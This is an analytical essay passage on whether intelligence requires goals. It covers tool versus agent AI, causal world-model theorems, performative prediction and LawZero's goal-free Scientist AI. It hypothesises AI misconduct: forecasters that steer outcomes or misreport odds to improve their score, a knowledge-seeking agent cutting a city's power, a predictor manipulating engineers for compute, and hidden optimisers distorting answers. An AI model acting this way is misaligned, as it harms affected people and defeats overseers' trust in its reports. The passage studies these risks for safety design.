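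Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would beat tools, partly because people would rather have a task done for them than be told how to do it. His other reason was that agents would be more intelligent, because the skills that let a system choose actions in the world also let it choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and when to consult a database. For example, a program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from a second cat photograph than from another dog photograph, so it does better if it can choose which it gets.

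Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a botanist wants to find the temperature at which a seed stops germinating. She knows it lies between 0 and 50 degrees and wants to locate it to within a twentieth of a degree, which leaves 1,000 possible intervals. Testing temperatures at random would take about a thousand tests or more. If she instead always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves it, and 10 are enough, since 2^10 is 1,024.

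Gwern also mentions AlphaGo, a program that learned to predict the moves in records of human Go games and reached roughly professional strength. It became superhuman only after it played against itself, which let it explore positions that were not in the records. This is good evidence that acting helps, but it concerns skill at winning, which is a goal by definition. It is less clear how much self-play would help a program whose task was to predict human moves.

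He offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools. An agent could choose to do nothing except answer questions, which would make it a tool, so it loses nothing by having more options. As he acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. Even if the proof is right, it supports only the advantage claim, that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool, and that comparison seems to assume that tools have some intelligence.

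Some of Gwern's examples also use "choose" loosely. Many neural networks give more weight to some parts of their input than to others, and he counts this as an action. But a trained network can calculate the weights by fixed arithmetic, without comparing one set with another. The botanist could likewise build a machine that always tests the middle of the range. It would find the answer in 10 tests without ever comparing two temperatures, so on the strict definition it would not be pursuing an objective.

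### Plans that somebody else carries out

Karnofsky's tool compares routes and picks the best, even though it doesn't act on its results. Yudkowsky emphasized this point in a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

Ngo suggested that a system that had mainly learned to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, so it might understand the world better than people do while being much less of an agent. He gave the example of the brain's visual cortex, which recognises objects impressively without obviously searching for anything. In his view, people pursue goals because evolution gave them emotions and rewards, and without these they would not be much worse at recognising patterns.

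Yudkowsky largely agreed about the visual cortex, but pointed out that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. He argued that harder thinking involves search. Mathematicians prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. Scientists have to think up hypotheses and then look for an experiment that would distinguish between them, which is a kind of planning.

Ngo then asked about a system that writes down excellent plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that finding the plan is already optimisation, whoever carries it out. Nearly all possible plans would achieve nothing useful, so a system that reliably finds effective ones must somehow select them for their outcomes. He added that even a time machine with no mind would be optimising if it produced such plans.

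This seems right, and it applies to Google Maps as well. A program that finds the fastest of a thousand routes has optimised journey time, even if the user never makes the journey. But the user supplies the destination, and nothing in the program favours one destination over another. It has an objective only while it is answering a question that contains one. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner which considered only hypothetical problems was a coherent idea and might be somewhat safer, but he warned that it would become dangerous as soon as somebody described the real world to it as one of those problems.

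*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason for caution. A tool that has to find the best plan within its owner's resources is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

However, many questions do not ask for a plan, such as "Will Lisbon flood if the council builds this wall?" A mind that answered only questions like this could still help the council plan how to avoid flooding next winter. If the council faces 10 yes-or-no decisions, it has 1,024 possible plans. A clerk could ask the mind about each plan and note the best, in which case the clerk would supply the goal and make the comparisons.

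If the council faces 60 such decisions, it has more than a billion billion possible plans, and asking about them all would take about 36,500 years at a million answers a second. Somebody would have to work out which plans were worth asking about, and doing that well takes a lot of intelligence. Yudkowsky's point therefore shows that an important part of intelligence involves optimising, but not that a mind without that part would have no intelligence, since it would still know what each wall would do.

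In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, similarly divide the work of intelligence into predicting, which is working out what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. On this account, the weather mind would do the predicting part of this work very well. As minds improve, their predictions converge, but the outcomes they steer towards need not. Two excellent forecasters will give nearly the same temperature for Thursday, but two excellent sailors may steer for different ports.

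*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that in practice AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. This could be true even if intelligence without goals were possible. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that his view of intelligence ruled out very little in principle, and he thought people might be able to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. He was mainly concerned about what the available methods would produce first.

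### When watching is not enough

Experiments provide a better case for the claim that finding things out requires a goal. Suppose a lamp in a locked workshop is on half the mornings, apparently at random, and a bell sometimes rings a minute later. Someone watching through the window finds that the bell rings on 80 per cent of mornings when the lamp is on and on 20 per cent when it is off. The lamp may affect the bell, or a hidden timer may control the lamp and separately make the bell more likely to ring on the same mornings.

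| | If the lamp affects the bell | If a hidden timer controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, bell rings | 40% of mornings | 40% of mornings |
| Lamp on, bell silent | 10% | 10% |
| Lamp off, bell rings | 10% | 10% |
| Lamp off, bell silent | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of the bell if a visitor switches the lamp on | 80% | 50% |

The last row differs because a visitor who switches the lamp on does not change the timer. The timer gives the bell an 80 per cent chance of ringing on half the mornings and a 20 per cent chance on the other half, so the average is 50 per cent.

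The watcher could record ten thousand mornings without learning which explanation is true, because both predict every observation equally well. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes the same point about machine learning. Without interventions or further assumptions, data about how two things vary together generally cannot show which causes which.

Now suppose she gets into the workshop and switches the lamp on herself on 20 mornings, and the bell rings on 16 of them. That result is about 47 times as likely if the lamp affects the bell as if it does not, so her confidence that it does should rise from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. She learned this by choosing an action for what it would reveal, which looks like pursuing a goal.

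However, she did not have to intervene herself. She would have learned as much from seeing a cat jump on the switch on those 20 mornings, even though the cat was not investigating anything. A mind that read the records of every laboratory in the world could learn the results of millions of interventions without making any. Most of those records exist because scientists wanted to know something, so much of what the mind knew would depend on somebody's goals, but it would not have to share those goals.

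A mind could also remain uncertain. If nobody ever touches the lamp, the best estimate of what would happen if somebody did is the average of 80 and 50 per cent, which is 65 per cent. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with no goals of its own that would average over competing theories in this way, without seeking an experiment to decide between them.

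A mind that never looked for evidence would know less than an experimenter, but it would not necessarily be less intelligent. Astronomers cannot experiment on stars, and nobody thinks them less intelligent than chemists for that reason. Chollet's definition supports this, because it bases intelligence on how much a learner gains from the experience it has. Still, a mind that never looked for evidence would miss many things it could easily have found out, which is a good reason to expect the most knowledgeable minds to be ones that investigate.

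### Wanting only to know

Even if a good investigator needs an objective, that objective might concern only its own thoughts. A mind that wanted only to learn would then have no preferences about the rest of the world. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents are a good test of this idea. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes them as having a utility function, as AIXI does, but one that motivates them to learn about their environment rather than to seek reward.

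Researchers have defined learning for these agents in two ways. An entropy-seeking agent prefers observations it cannot predict. An information-seeking agent prefers observations it expects to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

Suppose each agent is in a room with two buttons. The red button tosses a fair coin and shows the result. The green button opens a box that holds a fossil according to one theory and is empty according to another, and the two theories are equally likely.

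| Button | Unpredictability of the result | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Red, every time | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Green, first time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Green, after that | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent has no preference at first, but once it has opened the box it will press the red button forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that noise distracts such agents in this way from working out which environment they are in. The information-seeking agent opens the box, sees what is inside and has nothing left to gain from either button. It also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that knowledge-seeking agents avoid the usual choice between exploring and using what they already know, because their only task is to explore.

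Both agents change the world in order to learn. The information-seeking agent would open the box even if doing so would destroy the fossil. If such an agent controlled a power station, it might cut off a city's electricity to see what happened. It would prefer a blackout to normal service, but only for what it could learn. An objective about knowledge therefore leads to preferences about the world if the agent can affect it.

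How far an agent would go to learn more depends on what actions it can take. If it could only choose which of its stored records to read next, the same objective would lead it to read the most informative ones, and it would not take the city's electricity. If it could also buy computers, it would have a reason to do so, because more computing power would let it learn more.

So an objective over thoughts can be confined to thoughts, but only by limiting what the agent can do. Even then, such an agent is a weak counterexample to the constitutive claim, because a mind that pursues knowledge still has a goal. A better counterexample would be a learner that does not choose what to learn, like the forecaster who kept count of rainy mornings.

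### Searching for novelty

In 2011, the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley reported experiments in which a search did better without measuring progress towards its target. They used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that could steer a robot through a maze. In each generation, a program tested a set of networks, selected some and made altered copies of those. One version of the program selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit, while the other selected those whose robots finished furthest from where other robots had already been, regardless of where the exit was.

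In all 40 runs on the easier maze, both versions found a network that could reach the exit, but the search for novelty was about three times as fast. On the harder maze, the search for novelty succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, the search for the exit in 3, and random selection in 4.

The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit. A robot stuck behind a wall 2 metres from the exit scored better than one 9 metres away in the corridor that led there, so the program kept the first and discarded the second. The search for novelty didn't reward robots for reaching the same dead end again, so it explored other places.

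Lehman and Stanley described this as abandoning objectives, which is true in the sense that the program did not aim at the exit. Only the experimenters used the exit, to assess the results. But the program scored each network for novelty and selected the highest scorers, so it did have an objective in the sense used here. The places that counted as novel changed as the robots explored, but the scoring rule stayed the same.

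Later work on AI contains the same ambiguity. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines autonomous exploration as gathering information independently of any task goal, but then describes the explorer's "primary objective" as building an internal model of its surroundings.

The maze results therefore count against a simple version of the advantage claim, though they do not show that search works without an objective. Pursuing a goal can make a system worse at achieving it, and can also keep the system from learning about anything that does not seem to help. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents built on language models often miss details of their environment, because developers usually optimise them to finish a task in as few steps as possible.

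### What a competent agent must know

Two theorems show that, under certain conditions, achieving goals requires knowledge, even if gaining knowledge does not require goals. Both theorems concern world models. Researchers use this term for several different things, including simulators and programs that generate video, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

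Their theorem is about agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent must be able to see the whole state and get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes must not change over time. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then the front door, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

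The agent does not have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with a certain probability, this one must achieve it with at least 1 − δ times that probability, for every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows the agent's policy can then work out an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

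Suppose a lever opens a door 80 per cent of the time, so that 2P(1 − P) is 0.32. If an agent is perfect at goals with up to 101 steps, the error in the estimated probability is at most √(0.32 / 100), or about 0.06. If the agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the limit rises to √(0.32 / 50), or 0.08. Even an agent that often fails at long tasks must therefore contain fairly accurate information about its environment.

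The proof relies on giving the agent choices. In a simplified version, an observer tells a robot to pull the lever 100 times and gives it two ways to succeed. The robot succeeds if it presses a blue button first and the door then opens more than 60 times, or if it presses a red button first and the door opens 60 times or fewer. A competent robot presses blue, because the door will probably open about 80 times. The observer then repeats the test with numbers other than 60. The robot switches to red at around 80, so the observer can infer that the lever works about 80% of the time.

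An observer could not separate Ana's beliefs from her desires by watching her choices, but the robot's observer sets its goals and so already knows them.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model was more accurate when the agents could handle more steps, and the average error shrank at roughly the rate the theorem predicts. These results held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments the agent can only partly observe.

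Short-sighted agents are an exception. Suppose an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, and can try to open the door with a lever or a handle. If it always pulls the lever, the lever must be at least as likely to work as the handle. But the chances might be 80 and 20 per cent, or 51 and 49, or even 2 and 1. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, nobody can use its policy to put any limit on the individual probabilities. This fits the thermostat, which succeeds by reacting to the present temperature and needs no model of the house.

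Richens and Everitt earlier proved a related result about agents that keep the same goal while their environment changes. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment new to her. To judge their risks well from the first day, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms.

In the workshop, someone who bets well on the bell both when the timer is running and when a visitor has switched on the lamp must likewise have the right causal explanation. Suppose a bet on the bell is worth taking when the chance of it ringing exceeds 65 per cent. After the visitor switches on the lamp, the bet is good if the lamp affects the bell and bad if the timer controls both.

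This theorem also requires that the agent's decision not influence the parts of the environment that matter to its score, and that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves. The agent must also do well after a very wide range of interventions. For almost all such tasks, its policy then determines an approximate causal model, which becomes exact if the agent is perfect. The exceptions are environments whose numbers are so finely balanced that some cause makes no difference to the expected score.

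An obvious objection to both results is that an agent could follow a huge table listing the right action for every situation. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, answer that this would be unworkable in a complex environment, because the table would need an entry for every combination of circumstances. The theorems would still apply to an agent with such a table, since an observer could recover the probabilities from the table's entries. Containing a model, in the theorems' sense, is therefore a weak condition. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

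The theorems show that competence at many goals implies a world model, but having a world model does not imply having goals. The information that a lever opens a door 80 per cent of the time is equally useful to someone who wants the door open and someone who wants it shut. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any utility function that depends on the things the model describes. The model therefore cannot favour one utility function over another, so the utility function has to be supplied separately.

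A system with a good model might know exactly what every lever does and still plan badly, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Their method could then miss what the system knew.

The theorems also don't require the agent to have goals of its own. In the 2025 result, the goal is an input, like the destination that a user types into Google Maps. The 2024 result covers ordinary prediction tasks, where the agent's decision is its forecast and the utility is the forecast's accuracy. A forecaster could meet the conditions by being accurate after every intervention, whether it pursued accuracy or a judge simply scored it on accuracy.

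## Whether accurate prediction is itself a goal

Someone who thinks that intelligence requires an objective can say that a good forecaster has one, which is to forecast accurately. Patel suggested this in his 2025 interview with Sutton, after Sutton said that language models have no goals. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and Patel answered that predicting it is their goal. Sutton replied that this was not a goal because "It doesn't change the world". Predicting the tokens has no effect on which ones arrive. Patel conceded only that it was not a goal about the external world.

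If Patel is right, the weather mind is no counterexample to the constitutive claim, because it pursues accuracy.

Sutton's reason relies on too strict a definition of a goal. A woman watching a recording of an old football match cannot affect the final score, but she can still try to guess it by considering several scores and choosing the most likely. Her objective is to guess correctly, and she can affect whether she does.

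His description also fits training better than use. In training, the text already exists, so no prediction changes it. When somebody uses the finished model to write, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so each prediction can affect what comes later. Sutton partly accepts this when he describes the next token as what the model should say, not as what the world will do in response. But having effects doesn't imply having a goal, since a falling roof tile has effects too. Whether a predictor pursues accuracy depends on how it arrives at its predictions.

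### Being accurate and aiming at accuracy

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They say a system optimises for something only if it searches for high-scoring options, as the strict definition of pursuing an objective requires. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching for a good shape. They think neural networks that classify images are generally similar, because the search took place during training.

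Training can also produce a network that does search, such as one that plans routes through mazes, and the objective it uses may differ from the training objective. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to look for red things, and the difference won't show until it meets a blue door. Similarly, a predictor that pursued an objective might not be pursuing accuracy. If the thermometer in the training records always worked, a network could learn to aim at either the true temperature or the thermometer's reading, which differ if someone heats the bulb with a match.

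A chess program runs on fixed arithmetic and still compares moves, so the weather network's fixed arithmetic does not settle whether it searches. Two imaginary forecasters, the calculator and the chooser, differ in whether they search. The calculator turns the morning's readings into a 30 per cent chance of rain and announces it. The chooser does the same calculation, then works out how well every possible announcement would score on average and announces the one that would score best.

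A common score is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better. If the true chance of rain is 30 per cent, the expected losses are as follows.

| Announced chance of rain | Expected log loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The chooser therefore announces 30 per cent as well. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's real estimate always gives the best expected score, and the log loss is proper. Under any such rule, both forecasters will give the same forecast every day, so nobody could tell them apart by what they predict.

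Only the chooser pursues accuracy, but it needs an estimate of the chance of rain before it can work out the expected scores. Its search adds nothing to what it already knows about the weather, so if the calculator knows less than the chooser, that is not because it doesn't aim at a good score.

### Forecasts that affect what they forecast

The two forecasters can behave differently when a forecast influences the event. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If it prints 5 per cent, readers stay calm and the chance really is 5 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent would also be self-confirming, because enough readers would panic to make the chance 90 per cent.

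A forecast of 5 per cent has an expected log loss of −(0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95), or about 0.20, and a forecast of 90 per cent has one of about 0.33. If the chooser has to pick one of these two, it announces 5 per cent, because the outcome is then less uncertain. This steers the world towards the outcome that gives the chooser a better score. That outcome is also better for the depositors, but only by chance. If the self-confirming forecasts had been 20 and 99 per cent, the expected losses would have been about 0.50 and 0.06, and the chooser would have announced 99 per cent, making a run almost certain.

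A forecaster indifferent to consequences has no such reason to prefer either number. It will still affect the bank, because the newspaper has to print something or leave a gap that readers may notice. It has as much influence as the chooser, but it doesn't choose its forecast for the sake of that influence.

With more freedom, the chooser may stop being accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank-run example in which a formula turns each announcement into an actual chance of a run. The self-confirming forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Applying the log loss to their formula gives these results:

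| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The announcement that earns the highest score is about 97 per cent. It is slightly wrong, but it frightens enough extra depositors to make the outcome more certain, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it. A forecaster that tried to maximise its score would therefore ruin the bank and misreport the odds.

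Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never a self-confirming one, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 100 per cent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. They also show that the error has an upper limit that shrinks with the forecast's influence, so it vanishes for weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather. For questions with two possible answers, they can design scores that bring the best announcement arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but they prove that this cannot work in general for questions with three or more answers.

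They also find that some ways of learning lead to self-confirming forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for influence. In the same example, suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each week its forecaster announces the share that suffered runs after the previous announcement. If the forecaster starts at 50 per cent, about 48 per cent of banks suffer runs, so the next announcement is 48, then 45, and the forecasts eventually settle near 10. If the forecaster starts at 70, they climb towards 90. The starting forecast determines the result, and the forecaster never compares the outcome with few runs to the one with many.

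### Asking about every possible answer

A predictor can know what effects its answers would have without choosing the answers for those effects. Being indifferent to consequences therefore need not make it ignorant of them, or cause it to make mistakes when people act on its forecasts. In the bank example, somebody could ask it a separate question for each possible announcement, such as what the chance of a run would be if the newspaper printed 30 per cent. Each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the newspaper finally prints.

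Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the Scientist AI, their design for a predictor without goals, on questions of this kind. They say that making the answers accurate is an open problem, because most of the questions are about announcements that nobody will make.

If several forecasts are self-confirming, the predictor still needs a way to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Such a rule can still lead to bad outcomes. If committing least means being closest to even odds, the rule picks 90 per cent over 5 per cent in the first bank example and probably causes a run.

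*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design for the same system that gives this choice to a separate program. That program would choose the self-confirming forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, using criteria that people have written and can inspect. The complete system would then have a preference about banks, but the predictor inside it need not have one.

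### Three parts of agency

The Scientist AI is the main attempt to build a machine that is intelligent but has no goals. Its designers work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They begin their case for it by dividing agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run programs. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence is skill at acquiring and using knowledge, and includes learning, memory and reasoning.

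On this account, a weather mind that could only print forecasts would have plenty of intelligence, few affordances and no goals. This follows partly from a definition of intelligence that leaves goals out. Sutton could reject that definition, just as Fornasiere and colleagues could reject his. But they also make an empirical claim, that a system can have a great deal of intelligence without goals, and building such a system would test it.

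In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compared such a system to the laws of physics, which "don't have any preference for states of the world". His other comparison, to a very good simulator of those laws, is better because the laws predict nothing until somebody does the calculation. The simulator would calculate where an apple will land in the same way whether or not someone was under the tree.

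Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the absence of preference with two classifiers. Training adjusts the first to maximise log likelihood, which means making the labels in its training data as probable as possible. The second is trained the same way, except that its designers give one class double weight. Fornasiere and colleagues say that only the second has a preference.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 mushrooms with a certain appearance are poisonous. Log likelihood trains the classifier towards a prediction of 20 per cent, which matches the evidence. If each poisonous mushroom counts twice in training, the best prediction becomes 40 / (40 + 80), or about 33 per cent. A cautious cook might prefer this, because mistaking a poisonous mushroom for a safe one is the worse error.

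The preference belongs to the designers and has affected the second classifier's output, but it is a stretch to say that the classifier itself prefers anything. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high has no preference for heavier apples. Anyone who knows about the double weight can undo it, since an answer of 33 per cent always corresponds to 20 per cent in the evidence. The two classifiers contain the same knowledge about mushrooms, so the example supports the separation of knowledge from preference better than it shows a machine with a preference.

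Equal weights do not make training completely neutral either. When a network is too small to get everything right, its training examples influence which errors it makes. If nine in ten of the photographs come from Finland, it will probably do better on Finnish mushrooms than on Portuguese ones. Bengio and colleagues themselves require questions about safety to make up at least a certain share of the training. That requirement is a preference about which questions to answer well, and it need not favour one answer over another.

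### Recording who said what

A predictor could also pick up goals from its training data, because people write to persuade, flatter or sell. A program that learns to continue their text learns to do these things too. LawZero proposes changing the data so that each doubtful claim becomes a true statement about who made it. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth", which is true.

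Suppose half the cars on a used-car salesman's lot are sound. He calls all of those sound, along with about 80 per cent of the others, so he calls about 90 per cent of his cars sound. A program that had learned to continue his sales talk would output that claim nine times out of ten. A program that treated the claim as something to explain would allow for the fact that he would probably make it about an unsound car too, and would calculate the chance that the car is sound as 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56 per cent. If a mechanic calls about 90 per cent of the sound cars sound, but only 10 per cent of the others, the chance that a car she calls sound really is sound is 90 per cent.

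LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven mathematics would enter the data as facts. Everything else would enter as a record of who said it, where and when. During training, the system would have to consider the truth of each claim as one possible reason someone made it. A user could then ask whether a car is sound and get an estimate of its condition, whereas a program that imitated people might answer as a salesman would.

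This also answers Sutton's complaint that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. But the data would contain few certain facts about subjects such as politics or friendship, so the system would have to take the factual way of speaking it learned from science and apply it to subjects where it had rarely seen it used. Bengio and colleagues assume the system can do this, and they say the assumption needs testing. They specify what the program that sorts the data must achieve, but don't provide a finished version.

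### Training without regard to consequences

Even if the data recorded who said what, the chooser would still have a reason to steer the outcome. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose. To avoid creating a predictor like him, LawZero wants training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may depend on what the predictor's answers would cause.

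In practice, the system learns only from a fixed set of past data. Its designers must not reward it for the effects of its answers after release, or even choose the saved version that proved most accurate in use. Bengio explains that rewarding accuracy after release would give a predictor a reason to influence its engineers to provide more computing power, which would reduce its errors. He also rules out rewards for accuracy that the system only anticipates. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about the effects of its forecasts, as an economist can study bribery without taking bribes.

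Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical condition and illustrate it with a point that moves at random along the integers, one step to the right or left at a time. If the predictor announces any chance from 25 to 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance.

Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy does not constrain which one the predictor makes. The predictor could send the robot to tile 5 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the robot was to the left of that tile and 25 per cent whenever it was to the right. Its stated chances would always match the true ones, so it would be perfectly calibrated while also pursuing a goal about the robot.

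The condition rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat equally probable futures alike. Apart from the forecasts, the row of tiles is identical to its mirror image, so a predictor that pushes the robot right from tile 3 must push it equally hard left from tile −3. But a predictor steering the robot towards tile 5 would have to push it right from both tiles. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the condition does not rule out steering towards tile 0, since pushing inwards from both sides is symmetrical.

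They prove that the ideal Bayesian predictor, which starts with a broad range of theories and weights them by how well they explain the data, satisfies the condition. A useless predictor that gives the same answer to everything also satisfies it. A system can therefore be indifferent in this sense whether it knows almost nothing or has learned everything it could from its data. This is a good reason to treat indifference and intelligence as separate properties, although it doesn't show that ordinary training can produce both together.

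### Whether training could add a goal by accident

A real predictor would only approximate the ideal one, and some of its errors might form a pattern that served a goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for predictors that are dangerous, meaning that their answers, even after a safety filter, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. They group predictors by how far they are from the ideal and prove, under their assumptions, that:

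probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion untrained predictors in the worst group is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous is no more than one in a million.

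The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio argues that R is small by analogy with the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, random play would succeed about once in 10^200 games. To achieve a difficult goal by misleading people, a predictor would likewise have to make many errors that fitted together.

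Programs learn to win at Go despite those odds because one set of learned habits produces all 100 good moves. A single hidden goal could produce many coordinated errors in the same way. Bengio replies that training for Go rewards winning, whereas consequence-invariant training would not reward misleading anyone. That makes a large C less likely, but Bengio and colleagues assume a limit on C and do not prove that it is small. They say that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

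They list other limits. Their claims about accuracy assume enough data and computing power. The result does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people misusing good forecasts. It measures harm by the ideal predictor's estimates, which could be wrong, and it concerns only dangerous predictors. A predictor that nudged robots towards tile 5 for no harmful purpose would have a goal but not count as dangerous, so even a very small bound would not show that training had produced a predictor without goals.

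### Leaving the actions to another program

Earlier arguments held that the most knowledgeable minds will investigate, and that investigating requires acting. Bengio and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a competitive system would have to run experiments, ask questions and use tools such as databases. They reply that the component that acts can be separate from the predictor, which has to stay neutral. An ordinary program, which people can read and check, would decide when to search a database, and the predictor would receive the results as further evidence.

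The reply allows a learned component to choose the searches, but only if its success is measured by better estimates and not by effects on the world. Such a component would be optimising an objective, as would a mind that predicts the weather and spends its computing time where it would most reduce its errors. So the reply describes a predictor without an objective, helped by a component that may have one, rather than a whole investigator without an objective.

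A judge relies on detectives to collect evidence, but she would understand a case no better if she had collected it herself. Similarly, if the predictor understands the evidence and the search program only fetches it, the predictor has most of the system's intelligence, even though the search program has the objective. A defender of the constitutive claim would have to say that the predictor becomes intelligent only when it is connected to a search program. This argument is weaker if deciding what to search for takes as much understanding as answering the question, because much of the intelligence would then be in the search program.

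### Predicting someone else's goals

Some of the things worth predicting have goals. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, a predictor may have to find strong moves, and it may search through possible continuations to find them, as she does. The process that produces the prediction would then be optimising for a win.

A detective predicting which house a burglar will choose next has to think about open windows and absent owners, but she does not want to steal anything herself. She uses the burglar's goal to answer a question about him. Similarly, the predictor would use the grandmaster's goal only while answering a question about her.

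The difference is harder to maintain if a program carries out the predictions. A program that plays the move the grandmaster would most probably play is a chess player that tries to win. Fornasiere and colleagues make this point about language models, which often behave like agents because they produce text as people do, and people have aims. The Scientist AI's predictor would give only the probability that a statement is true. It could not play the burglar in a conversation, although another program could use its probabilities to compose such a conversation.

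The predictor might also acquire a goal while learning to model people who have goals. Bengio and colleagues would make the system explain its answers in statements to which it must also assign probabilities, and training would penalise explanations that didn't fit its other estimates. They concede that the system's internal numbers might contain knowledge it never puts into words, and that a hidden optimiser could give sensible explanations while distorting the answers that mattered.

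These worries suggest that a mind unable to work out how to achieve a goal would be poor at predicting people who can. Very good prediction may therefore require the ability to optimise for a hypothetical objective. That is a weaker requirement than having an objective of one's own, and the worries do not show that a predictor must adopt the goals it models.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

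A short program could turn a good predictor into an agent. Given 20 possible share purchases, it would use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of making a profit, then make the purchase with the highest chance. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, this program would act on its best option. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor this way. To make misuse harder, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and filter out questions about what a skilled person would do in the user's place.

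This is a serious objection to the proposal's safety. People who want money will build the agent, and a predictor that was harmless alone will have made it much more capable. But the objection also counts against the constitutive claim, because if a few lines of code can supply the goal, the intelligence must have come almost entirely from the predictor. The short program contains no knowledge of companies or markets, and replacing "profit" with "loss" would reverse the agent's goal without changing the predictor.

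### One quantity for perception and action

Active inference, a neurobiological theory associated with Karl Friston, seems to make prediction harder to separate from goals. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing the same quantity, free energy, which is roughly an upper limit on surprise. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's model gave it. A woman who expects hot tea and finds it cold can reduce the mismatch by changing her belief or by reheating the tea.

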